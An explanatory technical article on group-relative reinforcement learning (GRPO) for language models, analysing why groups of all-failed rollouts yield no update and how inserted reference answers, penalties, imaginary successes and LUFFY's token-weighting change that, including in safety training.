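# Adding reference answers and hints to reinforcement-learning groups in which every sampled response fails

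## Why does a group of failed answers teach the model nothing?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers train a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In mathematics, the grader is usually a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In safety training, it may be a second model that judges whether a reply to a harmful request broke a rule. Since 2024, many developers have used a group-relative form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and each score counts only in comparison with the others. When all the answers fail and get the same score, the comparison gives the training program no basis for changing the parameters. Most of the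 repairs that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 therefore supply a successful answer or part of one.

### From rewards to updates

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The resulting distribution over whole responses is called the policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and its reward is the grader's score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

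For each rollout, policy-gradient methods compute the change in parameters that would make that rollout more likely. They multiply this change by the reward minus a baseline, then average over rollouts, so rollouts that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for failed groups, even though a baseline that does not depend on the rollout itself leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

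The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. Shao and colleagues dropped this network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

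A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of the response receives the same advantage. Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; groups of 8 or 16 are now more common.

The advantages enter a clipped objective, which the training program maximizes:

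average over tokens of min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

Here ρ is the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. Clipping limits how much the objective can improve from raising a token's probability in one round. At the usual ε of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to anything above 0.012 improves the objective no more than raising it to 0.012. The KL term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen model, usually the one training started from. Some recipes also add an entropy bonus, which keeps the rollouts varied by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens.

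Rollouts from the current policy are on-policy, and text from any other source, such as a human, a stronger model or an older checkpoint, is off-policy. GRPO's samples are on-policy except for a small lag, which the importance ratio corrects. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence that sampling from the current model helps. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers, one using answers sampled in advance from the starting model and the other using answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two performed similarly early on, but the second did clearly better later.

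### Equal rewards cancel

If every rollout in a group earns 0, the mean reward is 0 and so is each rollout's difference from it. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, which makes the reward part of the objective 0 whatever the importance ratios are. The same happens when every rollout earns 1, so the reward contributes no update for prompts the model has mastered or for prompts it cannot solve at all.

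A harsher penalty does not help. Yu and colleagues, in *DAPO* (2025), score wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but eight wrong answers then average −1, so each answer's difference from the average is still zero. The same would be true if each scored −100. This is a problem for safety training, where failing on a harmful prompt means producing a violation, a response that breaks the rule being trained. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group has zero advantage even if every response in it is unsafe.

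Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the size of the update exactly. With k successes among G rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, one GRPO step on a prompt equals

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

With G = 8, the first factor is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and 0 for zero or eight successes. In an all-failure group, where every rollout gets the failing reward, the second factor has no successes to average, so the update has no direction. The identity applies to the on-policy first step and ignores clipping and the KL term.

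If the recipe has a KL term, it still acts on such a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect with 190 problems from the MATH benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that the KL penalty dominated the update on these problems. That penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which doesn't help when the starting model fails on them too. *DAPO* and many later recipes drop the penalty, so a group of failed answers contributes nothing to the update.

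Failed rollouts can receive a negative advantage if the baseline is something other than the group's own mean. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with a weak prior on the success rate. After eight failures in eight attempts, it estimates the rate at 1/10 instead of 0, so every failure scores below the baseline. In an ablation that applied the prior to all-success groups too, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.2%. This small gain is roughly what one would expect, because lowering the probability of eight wrong answers frees probability for every other possible text, and nearly all of that is wrong too. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead ranks the failures by how closely the model's internal states resemble those it had during correct rollouts. This ranking does give training a direction, but it depends on successes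 collected beforehand.

### The chance of a mixed group

Let p be the probability that a single rollout succeeds. If the rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A group contains both outcomes in the remaining cases:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

When p is small this is roughly G × p, so the chance of any update falls in proportion to the success rate.

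| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The table covers two situations that look the same inside one group of eight. At p = 0.001, about 3,000 rollouts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At p = one in a billion, the same chance takes about three billion rollouts, which is too many to run in practice. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every finite text some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, and "never" here means that a success is not expected within the sampling budget.

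Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that more sampling can recover most of the lost signal. On a subset of the Open-R1 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% with one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. They call the collapse "a statistical artifact of undersampling", and their method keeps sampling on hard prompts until it finds enough successes. For their setting this seems right. But their argument relies partly on developers usually filtering training prompts for moderate difficulty in advance, and even so, nearly a fifth of these problems went unsolved in 256 attempts.

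Zhang and colleagues tested a modest form of extra sampling. They used half the rollout budget for a first pass and the rest to retry the failed prompts, two rollouts at a time, stopping at the first success. The share of all-failure prompts fell from 33.6% to 26.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 17.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one, so most of these prompts still had no successful rollout.

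More randomness does not clearly help with the remaining problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. With plain reinforcement learning, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. An entropy bonus barely changed the share of solvable problems, while entropy grew out of control. Looser clipping did no better. When 256 easy problems were added to 256 hard ones, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off below that of the run trained on hard problems alone.

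### How often it happens

The share of all-failure groups depends on the model and the prompts. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of about 17,000 competition-style problems, and found that the model solved fewer than half of them even once in 32 attempts. But 32 straight failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 9%, so more attempts would produce correct answers to some of the unsolved problems. Each attempt was also limited to 16,000 tokens, and Qu and colleagues warn that a short limit makes problems look harder than they are.

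In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted the prompts for which a model never sampled a correct answer during a whole GRPO run. The share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. All three models trained on the same 15,000 prompts for 500 steps of 128 prompts, so each prompt came up about four times. A prompt that was never solved therefore had about 34 failed answers for the first two models and half as many for the third. The 1.3% seems inconsistent with the count on DAPO-MATH-17K for what is nominally the same model, but the prompts differ, and the 1.3% covers a run in which the model was improving. Before training, the share for Qwen3-4B was 21.8%.

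Larger figures usually also count groups in which every response succeeds. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. For groups of 64, the share is still 17%. Only 4.0% of the problems had no success in the 64 attempts, while 7.2% had no failure. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports groups without differences in reward in 58.8% of the steps of a training run on MATH, rising from 53.6% early to 61.8% late. The rise probably comes more from problems the model always solves than from problems it never solves, since a model normally solves more as it trains, but the figures do not separate the two.

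Zhang and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at successive checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-failure prompts and each variant's test score relative to the better of the two. The share tracks performance closely, but the correlation does not establish how much of the performance gap all-failure groups cause. A better model fails fewer problems whatever made it better, and successive checkpoints of two runs are hardly independent observations. The formula gives a stronger reason to think these groups hold a model back, because the model has the most left to learn from these prompts and learns nothing from them under GRPO.

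### What common practice does with them

Common practice discards such groups. The best-known method, dynamic sampling from *DAPO*, drops every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Yu and colleagues introduced it mainly because all-correct prompts become more common during training and leave fewer useful prompts in each batch. It was the last of several additions to their recipe and raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Later recipes adopted the filter, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on it.

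The benefit is less certain than that one step suggests. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75 and was then lower with dynamic sampling than without it. Dynamic sampling also used substantially more compute, because the model had to generate the rollouts that were discarded. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, which replaced the language model with 6,000 independent success rates, learning was fastest with the filter but required 3.5 times as many samples.

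Discarding an all-failure prompt has little direct effect, because its update was already zero. But its place in the batch goes to a prompt the model can already solve some of the time, and Liao and colleagues object that this tilts training towards easier material. This is a bigger concern for safety training than for mathematics training. A model that misses the hardest competition problems is still useful, but safety training is meant to fix the model's behaviour on harmful prompts where it violates every time, and discarding would remove those prompts.

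Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that filtering and reallocated sampling make better use of existing training signal but cannot create any where the success probability is effectively zero. In that case, the trainer can add a reference response written by a person, a stronger model or an older checkpoint, and let GRPO compare the model's failures with it. Or the trainer can show the model a hint, such as the opening lines of a solution, to help it write a successful response itself.

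## What does one inserted success do to the failed answers around it?

Suppose all seven of a model's responses to a prompt fail, and the trainer adds a successful reference response as the eighth. GRPO then computes the advantages over all eight rewards. Yan, Li and colleagues call this mixed-policy GRPO in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025). It is the core of their method, LUFFY, which also uses seven sampled responses and one reference response.

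The reference gets a positive advantage, so training makes its text more likely. The seven failures, whose advantage was zero before, now get a negative one. When the model almost never succeeds, these penalties carry very little information about what it should do instead, and nearly all of the useful training signal comes from the reference's text.

### The advantages in a group of eight

With a reward of 0 for each failure and 1 for the reference, the advantages are the same as when one of the model's own eight rollouts succeeds, +2.65 for the reference and −0.38 for each failure, because the formula uses only the rewards and ignores who wrote the text. For a group of G responses with one success, the general values are

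success: √(G − 1)  failure: −1 / √(G − 1)

so in a group of 64 they would be +7.94 and −0.13.

Some recipes, including that of Yan and colleagues, subtract the mean, here 0.125, but don't divide by the standard deviation. The reference then gets an advantage of +0.875, and each failure gets −0.125. With or without the division, the advantages add up to zero, so the reference's advantage equals the seven failures' combined advantage in magnitude.

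The GRPO update was designed for a model's own samples, so applying it to text from another source needs justification. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the update without assuming anything about who wrote the responses. They start from an objective that balances higher reward against distance from the current policy. At its optimum, the difference in log-probability between any two responses has changed from its current value in proportion to the difference in their rewards. One gradient step towards satisfying this condition for every pair in the group gives the GRPO update without standardization or clipping. The researchers also warn that the derivation does not guarantee a good policy from arbitrary data.

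In the pairwise view, the group of eight contains 28 pairs. Seven match the reference with a failure, and the update widens the gap in each. The other 21 match one failure with another and contribute nothing, because their rewards are equal. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that every failed response in a group with a success gets the same negative advantage, whatever its error and however much of it was right, so a solution with one slip in the last line is treated the same as nonsense.

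### Harsher scores and graded scores

A harsher score for violations could not help while all the responses failed, and under standardization it still doesn't help once the group contains a success. If the seven violations score −1 and the reference scores 1, the mean is −0.75, the standard deviation is 0.66, and the advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65. If the violations score −100, the standard deviation grows to 33.4 and the advantages stay the same. Seven mildly rude replies therefore produce the same advantages as seven sets of instructions for a weapon.

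Without the division, the size of the penalty does change the advantages. Violations scored −1 get −0.25 each and violations scored −100 get −12.6, but the reference's advantage grows by the same factor, from +1.75 to +88.4. It remains seven times the size of each violation's, so the harsher score acts like a higher learning rate on that prompt.

Standardization preserves differences in severity within a group, and these cause a different problem. Many safety recipes use a reward model that scores each response on a continuous scale. Suppose the seven violations score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference scores 0.9. The mean is 0.275, which is below the scores of the two mildest violations, so training makes those two more likely even though both break the rule. The table gives the advantages without division by the standard deviation.

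| Response | Seven violations alone | With the reference | With the reference and a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three violations at 0.1 | −0.086 | −0.175 | −0.4 |
| Two violations at 0.2 | +0.014 | −0.075 | −0.3 |
| Two violations at 0.3 | +0.114 | +0.025 | −0.2 |
| Reference at 0.9 | none | +0.625 | +0.4 |

Adding the reference helps. Without it, four of the seven violations have positive advantages, and the two mildest would get +1.37 each after standardization. With it, those two get +0.10 each, while the reference gets +2.51. If scores are capped at 1, no single reference can make their advantages negative, because the mean would exceed their score of 0.3 only if the reference scored above 1.1. A second reference at 0.9 would be enough.

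Giving the worst violation an extreme score can make training reinforce the other violations. In a group with six violations scored −1, one scored −100 and a reference scored 1, the mean is −13.1. The six ordinary violations are well above that mean, so each gets a standardized advantage of +0.37, compared with +0.43 for the reference. Training therefore reinforces each of them nearly as strongly as the safe reply.

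In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed failures with positive advantages in an actual training run. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two candidate solutions was correct, with rewards of −2, −1, 0.5 and 1. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a response that picked the wrong candidate and scored −1 received an advantage of +0.125. In one batch early in training, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

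Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a fixed threshold for correctness, which was 0 in their task. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 0.5, which makes all seven violations negative. In their measurements, a model trained on coding tasks improved only from 60.2% to 61.7% on mathematics, and fell from 67.1% to 65.5% on coding itself. The threshold also has to separate violations from safe replies, which is hard when the reward model's scores are poorly calibrated.

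*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about safety training, where some unsafe responses can get positive advantages just for being less unsafe than the rest. Pass-or-fail rewards prevent this, because a single success in the group puts every violation below the mean.

### How much a penalty teaches

Return to rewards of 0 and 1, where all seven failures have the same negative advantage. What the penalty teaches follows from a short calculation. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that the gradient of a response's log-probability, averaged over responses sampled from the policy, is also zero. This is the score-function identity. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average splits into two parts:

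p × (average gradient of successes) + (1 − p) × (average gradient of failures) = 0

The first part equals ∇p, the direction in which the success rate rises fastest. Hence

average gradient of failures = −∇p / (1 − p)

Now give every failure an advantage of −b. The average push on the parameters is

b × ∇p / (1 − p) = b × p / (1 − p) × (average gradient of successes)

On average, then, penalizing failures moves the model towards success, even if no one shows it a success. But the push is proportional to the success rate p. When p is one in a thousand, the push is about a thousandth of what the same weight on a typical success would produce, and when p is one in a billion, it is about a billionth.

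*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for groups in which every response fails. A fixed penalty on such groups raises the chance that at least one response in the next group succeeds. The paper describes the resulting signal as full strength when p is small. The factor in front of ∇p is then close to 1, but ∇p itself shrinks with p, so the signal is weakest on the prompts the model is least likely to solve.

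If the inserted reference is the only success in a standardized group of eight, Bay and Yearick's identity gives an update of 0.33 times the difference between the reference's gradient and the average gradient of the failures. When p is close to zero, the failures' average gradient is close to zero in expectation. The update is then roughly 0.33 times the gradient of the reference's log-probability, which is supervised fine-tuning on the reference with a smaller step, plus noise from the sampled failures. This assumes that the trainer uses the reference's plain log-likelihood. Weighting its tokens by the policy's own probabilities, as the basic form of mixed-policy GRPO does, would also shrink the reference's contribution.

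### Three possible responses

For example, suppose a model has only three possible responses: violation A with probability 0.6, violation B with probability 0.399 and the safe reply with probability 0.001. Each response has a logit, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The next table shows how a penalty or a reward of size 1 changes the three logits.

| Training signal | Violation A | Violation B | Safe reply |
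|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize a sampled A | −0.400 | +0.399 | +0.001 |
| Penalize a sampled B | +0.600 | −0.601 | +0.001 |
| Average over sampled violations | −0.0006 | −0.0004 | +0.001 |
| Reward the safe reference | −0.600 | −0.399 | +0.999 |

Penalizing A raises B's logit 399 times as much as the safe reply's. If the trainer applies the first row once as a full step, A falls from 0.6 to 0.40, B rises from 0.399 to 0.60, and the safe reply rises from 0.001 to 0.001003. The most likely reply is now B, which is also a violation. Penalizing B would then reverse most of this change.

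Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for single tokens. Penalizing the sampled token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely.

The reference raises the safe logit by 0.999, about 1,000 times as much as the average penalty does. The ratio is the same in the full group of eight, where the seven penalties, each with a weight of 0.125, together match the reference's weight of 0.875. At that weight, the reference also lowers the logits of violations A and B by 0.525 and 0.349, whereas the seven penalties together change each by less than 0.001 on average.

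### Where penalties have worked

Some experiments seem to contradict this account. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems using only its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, nearly matching GRPO's 76.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%, while GRPO reduced it to 95.5% and training on right answers alone reduced it to 91.2%.

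These results fit the formula quite well. The model could already solve almost every problem in some of its attempts, so penalising a wrong answer shifted probability towards right answers that were nearly as likely. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what the model knows and do not introduce entirely new behaviours. But when a model always answers a harmful prompt with a violation, the plausible alternatives are mostly other violations.

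The experiments by Nie and colleagues are a harder test, because 54.75% of the groups contained no correct answer in a logged run with GRPO's usual baseline. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of four. Over seven repetitions, accuracy rose from 25.5% to only 28.4% with the usual baseline, and to 73.8% with a fixed advantage of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Single runs with the fixed advantage ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 81.7% for the usual baseline against 85.8% for the fixed advantage.

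This is good evidence that discarding all-failure groups can hurt training when groups are small. It is weaker evidence about prompts with a success rate near zero. Nie and colleagues report that 57.5% of the prompts had a success rate of 0 at the start, but their figures match what two rollouts per prompt would give, and a model that succeeds one time in three fails twice in a row 44% of the time. The large improvement from doubling the group size also suggests that the model could already solve many of these prompts some of the time. The fixed advantage also changes the weights in mixed groups and rewards groups in which every answer is right, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from penalizing failed groups.

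### Limits of the average

The derivation describes an average over many samples, but a trainer has only seven. In the three-response example, the expected split of the seven violations is 4.2 A and 2.8 B. If the actual split is five to two, penalties of 0.125 each lower A's logit by 0.10 and raise B's by almost as much. If it is four to three, A's logit rises by 0.025, even though A received more penalties than B. The safe logit rises by 0.0009 in both cases. In a single step, the penalties therefore mostly shift probability among the violations, in a direction that depends on which ones happened to be sampled.

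Adding a reference answer does remove one source of noise. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in ordinary GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, the expected update comes entirely from rare mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures, so the update's variance is high relative to its squared mean. A reference makes every all-failure group mixed, so every step includes a push towards success.

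Clipping limits the penalties further when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts. As Yao and colleagues explain, a token with a negative advantage drops out of the gradient once its probability has fallen below 1 − ε times its value at sampling, a 20% fall at the usual setting. Different tokens reach that limit at different times, so the cancellation between A and B is no longer exact. But clipping only removes part of the penalty and doesn't push the model towards a safe reply.

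Repeated updates could matter more, because each one changes the probabilities used in the next. *e3* (2025) analyses a policy that puts most of its probability on one wrong action and very little on any other. Penalizing that action spreads probability over the rarer ones, including the right one, and raises the policy's entropy. If A had probability 0.998 and B and the safe reply 0.001 each, a penalty on A would raise the other two equally, and the model might soon sample the safe reply by itself. Penalties are thus more promising when the right answer has few strong competitors. In the original example they are slow. With small steps, the average penalty must be applied with a total weight of about 330 to double the safe reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, while a reference needs a total weight of about 0.5. If the safe reply starts at one in a million, doubling its probability takes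 a total weight of about 330,000 with penalties and still about 0.5 with a reference.

The three-response model also gives each response its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Penalizing compliance with one harmful request may therefore increase refusals on another that the model already sometimes refuses, and those successes may in turn raise p on the first. The formula covers only the effect of a prompt's own failures on that prompt, so it does not rule out such transfer. Transfer can also do damage, for instance if penalizing violations makes ordinary sentences less likely in harmless answers. Zhu and colleagues give a reason to expect this damage to be limited. The penalty on a token shrinks as the model's probability for it approaches 1, which protects much of ordinary grammar.

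### An imaginary success

If the reference were only needed to make the failures' advantages negative, the trainer could use its reward without its text. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding one imaginary response with the highest possible reward to every group when it computes the mean and standard deviation. The imaginary response has no text, so it has no log-probability for training to raise.

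All-failure groups are common enough to make learning from them attractive. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which proposes another way to do so, reports that nearly 45% of groups of 16 were entirely wrong early in a training run and about 35% still were at the end. With eight failures at reward 0 and an imaginary success at reward 1, the mean reward is 0.111 and each failure gets an advantage of −0.35. With seven failures and a real reference, each failure gets −0.38, so the two methods penalize failures about equally. They differ in how they treat the success, because the imaginary one would get an advantage of +2.83 but there is no response to apply it to.

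The method also changes groups that already contain a success. With one right answer in eight, Nan and colleagues report that the advantage of the right answer drops from 2.47 to 1.76 and that of the wrong ones from −0.35 to −0.50. (Their ordinary GRPO values, 2.47 and −0.35, are slightly smaller in magnitude than 2.65 and −0.38 because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.) The advantages in a group now always add up to less than zero, which keeps the model's answers more varied but can make training unstable. To limit the instability, they clip penalties more tightly (0.16) than rewards (0.24). When they tried fixed advantages of −1 for wrong answers and +0.1 for right ones, one run collapsed, and the number of problems the model solved in every attempt fell sharply.

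Nan and colleagues tested the full method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, measuring accuracy averaged over budgets from 1 to 256 attempts. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 31.3, compared with 28.3 for GRPO. Most of this gain came from the imaginary reward and the new clipping, which brought the score to 30.5 without the all-failure groups. Including those groups added 0.7. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences are small in absolute terms. On AMC23, another American competition, the all-failure groups added 1.7 of a total gain of 5.1.

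A larger penalty did not help either. Using four imaginary successes instead of one doubles the advantage of the failures in an all-failure group to −0.71, but the AIME score fell to 28.9, barely above GRPO's. NGRPO also did no better than GRPO in safety tests by Chen and colleagues, who argue that such feedback only distinguishes among the sampled responses and does not specify what a safe one should look like. To teach that, the training program needs the reference's text and a rule for how strongly to learn from each of its tokens.

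## How does LUFFY learn from an answer the model did not write?

LUFFY weights each token of the reference response according to the probability the policy already gives it. Tokens with a probability of around 10% get the most weight, while tokens the policy almost never produces get very little. Yan and colleagues adopted this rule because a simpler one quickly made the model's answers too uniform. In their experiments, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 4.6 points on mathematics, but inserting the reference without this weighting did slightly worse than GRPO.

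### One trace and seven rollouts

The references are solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. Yan and colleagues call these solutions traces. They started with 94,000 problems in OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection, and dropped every trace that was longer than 8,192 tokens or that a checking program marked wrong. That left about 45,000 problems, each with a correct trace.

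For each problem, the policy samples seven rollouts and the training program adds the trace as the eighth response. The trace always earns a reward of 1, because it has already passed the checking program. If k of the seven rollouts succeed, its advantage, which LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, is

1 − (k + 1)/8 = (7 − k)/8

This is 0.875 when every rollout fails, 0.5 when three succeed and 0 when all seven do.

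LUFFY adds the trace to every group, including groups in which the model has already succeeded. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, states this explicitly. The model therefore also learns to imitate the trace on problems it can sometimes solve. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the trace's advantage averages 0.875 × (1 − p), so on a problem the model solves half the time, the trace still gets half the advantage it gets when every rollout fails.

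The trace's share of the positive advantage also shrinks as the model improves. Every successful rollout gets the same advantage as the trace, so when k rollouts succeed, the trace's share is 1/(k + 1). That is all of the positive advantage when every rollout fails and a quarter when three succeed. Early in training, differences in length counteract this, because the loss adds up a term for every token and the model's answers are shorter than DeepSeek-R1's, so a long trace contributes many more terms than a short correct rollout.

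### From importance ratio to token probability

The objective that the training program maximizes has an off-policy part for the trace and an on-policy part for the rollouts:

(1/Z) × [ sum over trace tokens of f(r)·A_trace + sum over rollout tokens of min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

Z is a normalizing factor, and the on-policy part is the usual GRPO objective. In the off-policy part, r compares the current policy with the policy that generated the trace, and f is the shaping function. In plain mixed-policy GRPO, f(r) = r.

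To obtain r, the training program feeds the problem and the trace to the policy and reads off the probability of each trace token given the tokens before it. In principle, it then divides this by the probability DeepSeek-R1 gave the same token. This is importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. If the policy would write a token with probability 0.1 and DeepSeek-R1 would write it with probability 0.5, the token is five times as common in DeepSeek-R1's text as in the policy's, so it should count a fifth as much.

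Yan and colleagues skip the division by setting the teacher's probability to 1 for every token. DeepSeek-R1 and the trained models split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities cannot be matched token by token, and public datasets usually contain only the text, without the probabilities. r is then just the policy's own probability for the token, so the token in the example gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Because r is no longer a true importance ratio, the update is biased. *MOER* (2026), a later method built on the same framework, describes the substitution as standard practice.

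LUFFY also removes clipping from the off-policy part, on the grounds that clipping would be unbalanced when the teacher's probability is 1. The removal makes no difference for a correct trace. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2, and the lower limit has no effect on a response with a positive advantage because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. Clipping would matter only if a trace could receive a negative advantage, and the initial filter prevents that.

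### Why plain mixing made entropy collapse

Yan and colleagues found that entropy, the spread of the policy's probability over next tokens, fell almost to zero after about 200 steps of ordinary GRPO training. It fell much faster with plain mixing, even though every run included a small entropy bonus. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer each time, so it explores little and its rollouts rarely receive different rewards.

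Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to weighting each trace token by the policy's own probability. The plain objective for a trace token is its probability π multiplied by the advantage. The gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, so a token with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Training therefore mostly strengthens the parts of the trace that the model would probably have written anyway.

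A small example shows how this leads to near-certainty. Suppose that at a certain kind of step the traces continue with token A nine times in ten and with token B once in ten, and that the policy chooses only between these two. If the policy gives A probability q, the plain objective is on average

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × q

This increases up to q = 1, so the best policy under the plain objective always writes A, although the teacher sometimes writes B. Maximizing log-likelihood, as SFT does, would give q = 0.9 and match the teacher. Plain mixing thus pushes the policy towards the teacher's most common choice and removes the rarer ones, which may be the steps the model most needs to learn.

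### The shaping function

LUFFY replaces the ratio r with

f(r) = r / (r + 0.1)

This function rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising a token's probability from 0 to 0.1 brings f to 0.5, and raising it from there to 1 adds only another 0.41, so making a likely token more likely gains little. In the two-token example, the shaped objective is highest at q = 0.8, which leaves B twice as likely as it is in the traces. This fits with Yan and colleagues' finding that entropy under LUFFY stayed above that of ordinary GRPO throughout training and sometimes rose.

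The effect on a single token follows from the chain rule. The gradient of f(π) is f′(π) × π times the gradient of log π, and log π changes at a rate of 1 − π as the token's own logit increases. For an advantage of 1, the push on the logit is therefore

f′(π) × π × (1 − π), with f′(π) = 0.1 / (π + 0.1)²

For the plain ratio, f′ is 1. For log-likelihood, the push is 1 − π, because SFT gives every token's log-probability a coefficient of 1 (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

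| Probability of the reference token | Plain ratio | Shaped ratio | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

The columns are easiest to compare by the proportions within them, since a different learning rate would rescale a whole column. Under the plain ratio, a token with probability 0.9 gets as strong a push as one at 0.1 and about 90 times the push of one at 0.001. Shaping cuts the push on the token at 0.9 to a tenth and multiplies the push on the token at 0.1 by 2.5. It also multiplies the push on the rarest token by almost ten, but that only brings it level with the token at 0.9, which hardly needs training.

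The shaped push is strongest at a probability of 0.083, and it exceeds the plain one for every token with a probability below about 0.22. Shaping therefore favours moderately unlikely tokens, but for very unlikely ones the push is only roughly 10 times the token's probability. At a probability of one in a million, it is about 0.00001, while the log-likelihood push is still almost 1. This matters a great deal for a model that always violates a safety rule, because the first few words of a refusal may be tokens it almost never produces after a harmful prompt.

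*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which uses teacher outputs to adapt base models to a new domain, identifies the same factor of π as the reason standard mixed-policy updates give very unlikely tokens too little gradient. Its correction gives tokens with a probability below about 0.1 an update similar to that of log-likelihood training, and switches off once their probability has risen. This fixes the weak gradient on unlikely tokens, but it also makes the model imitate more strongly text that it is unlikely to produce itself.

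Shaping also gives the trace less weight than its advantage alone would. The coefficient on a trace token's log-probability, f′(π) × π, is at most 0.25, whereas a token from the model's own rollout has a coefficient of 1 at the first update. A successful rollout therefore has at least four times the trace's weight per token, even though both get the same advantage. Failed rollouts also have this larger weight, so in a group with seven failures, the advantages add up to zero but the weighted trace doesn't balance the penalties as it would under log-likelihood.

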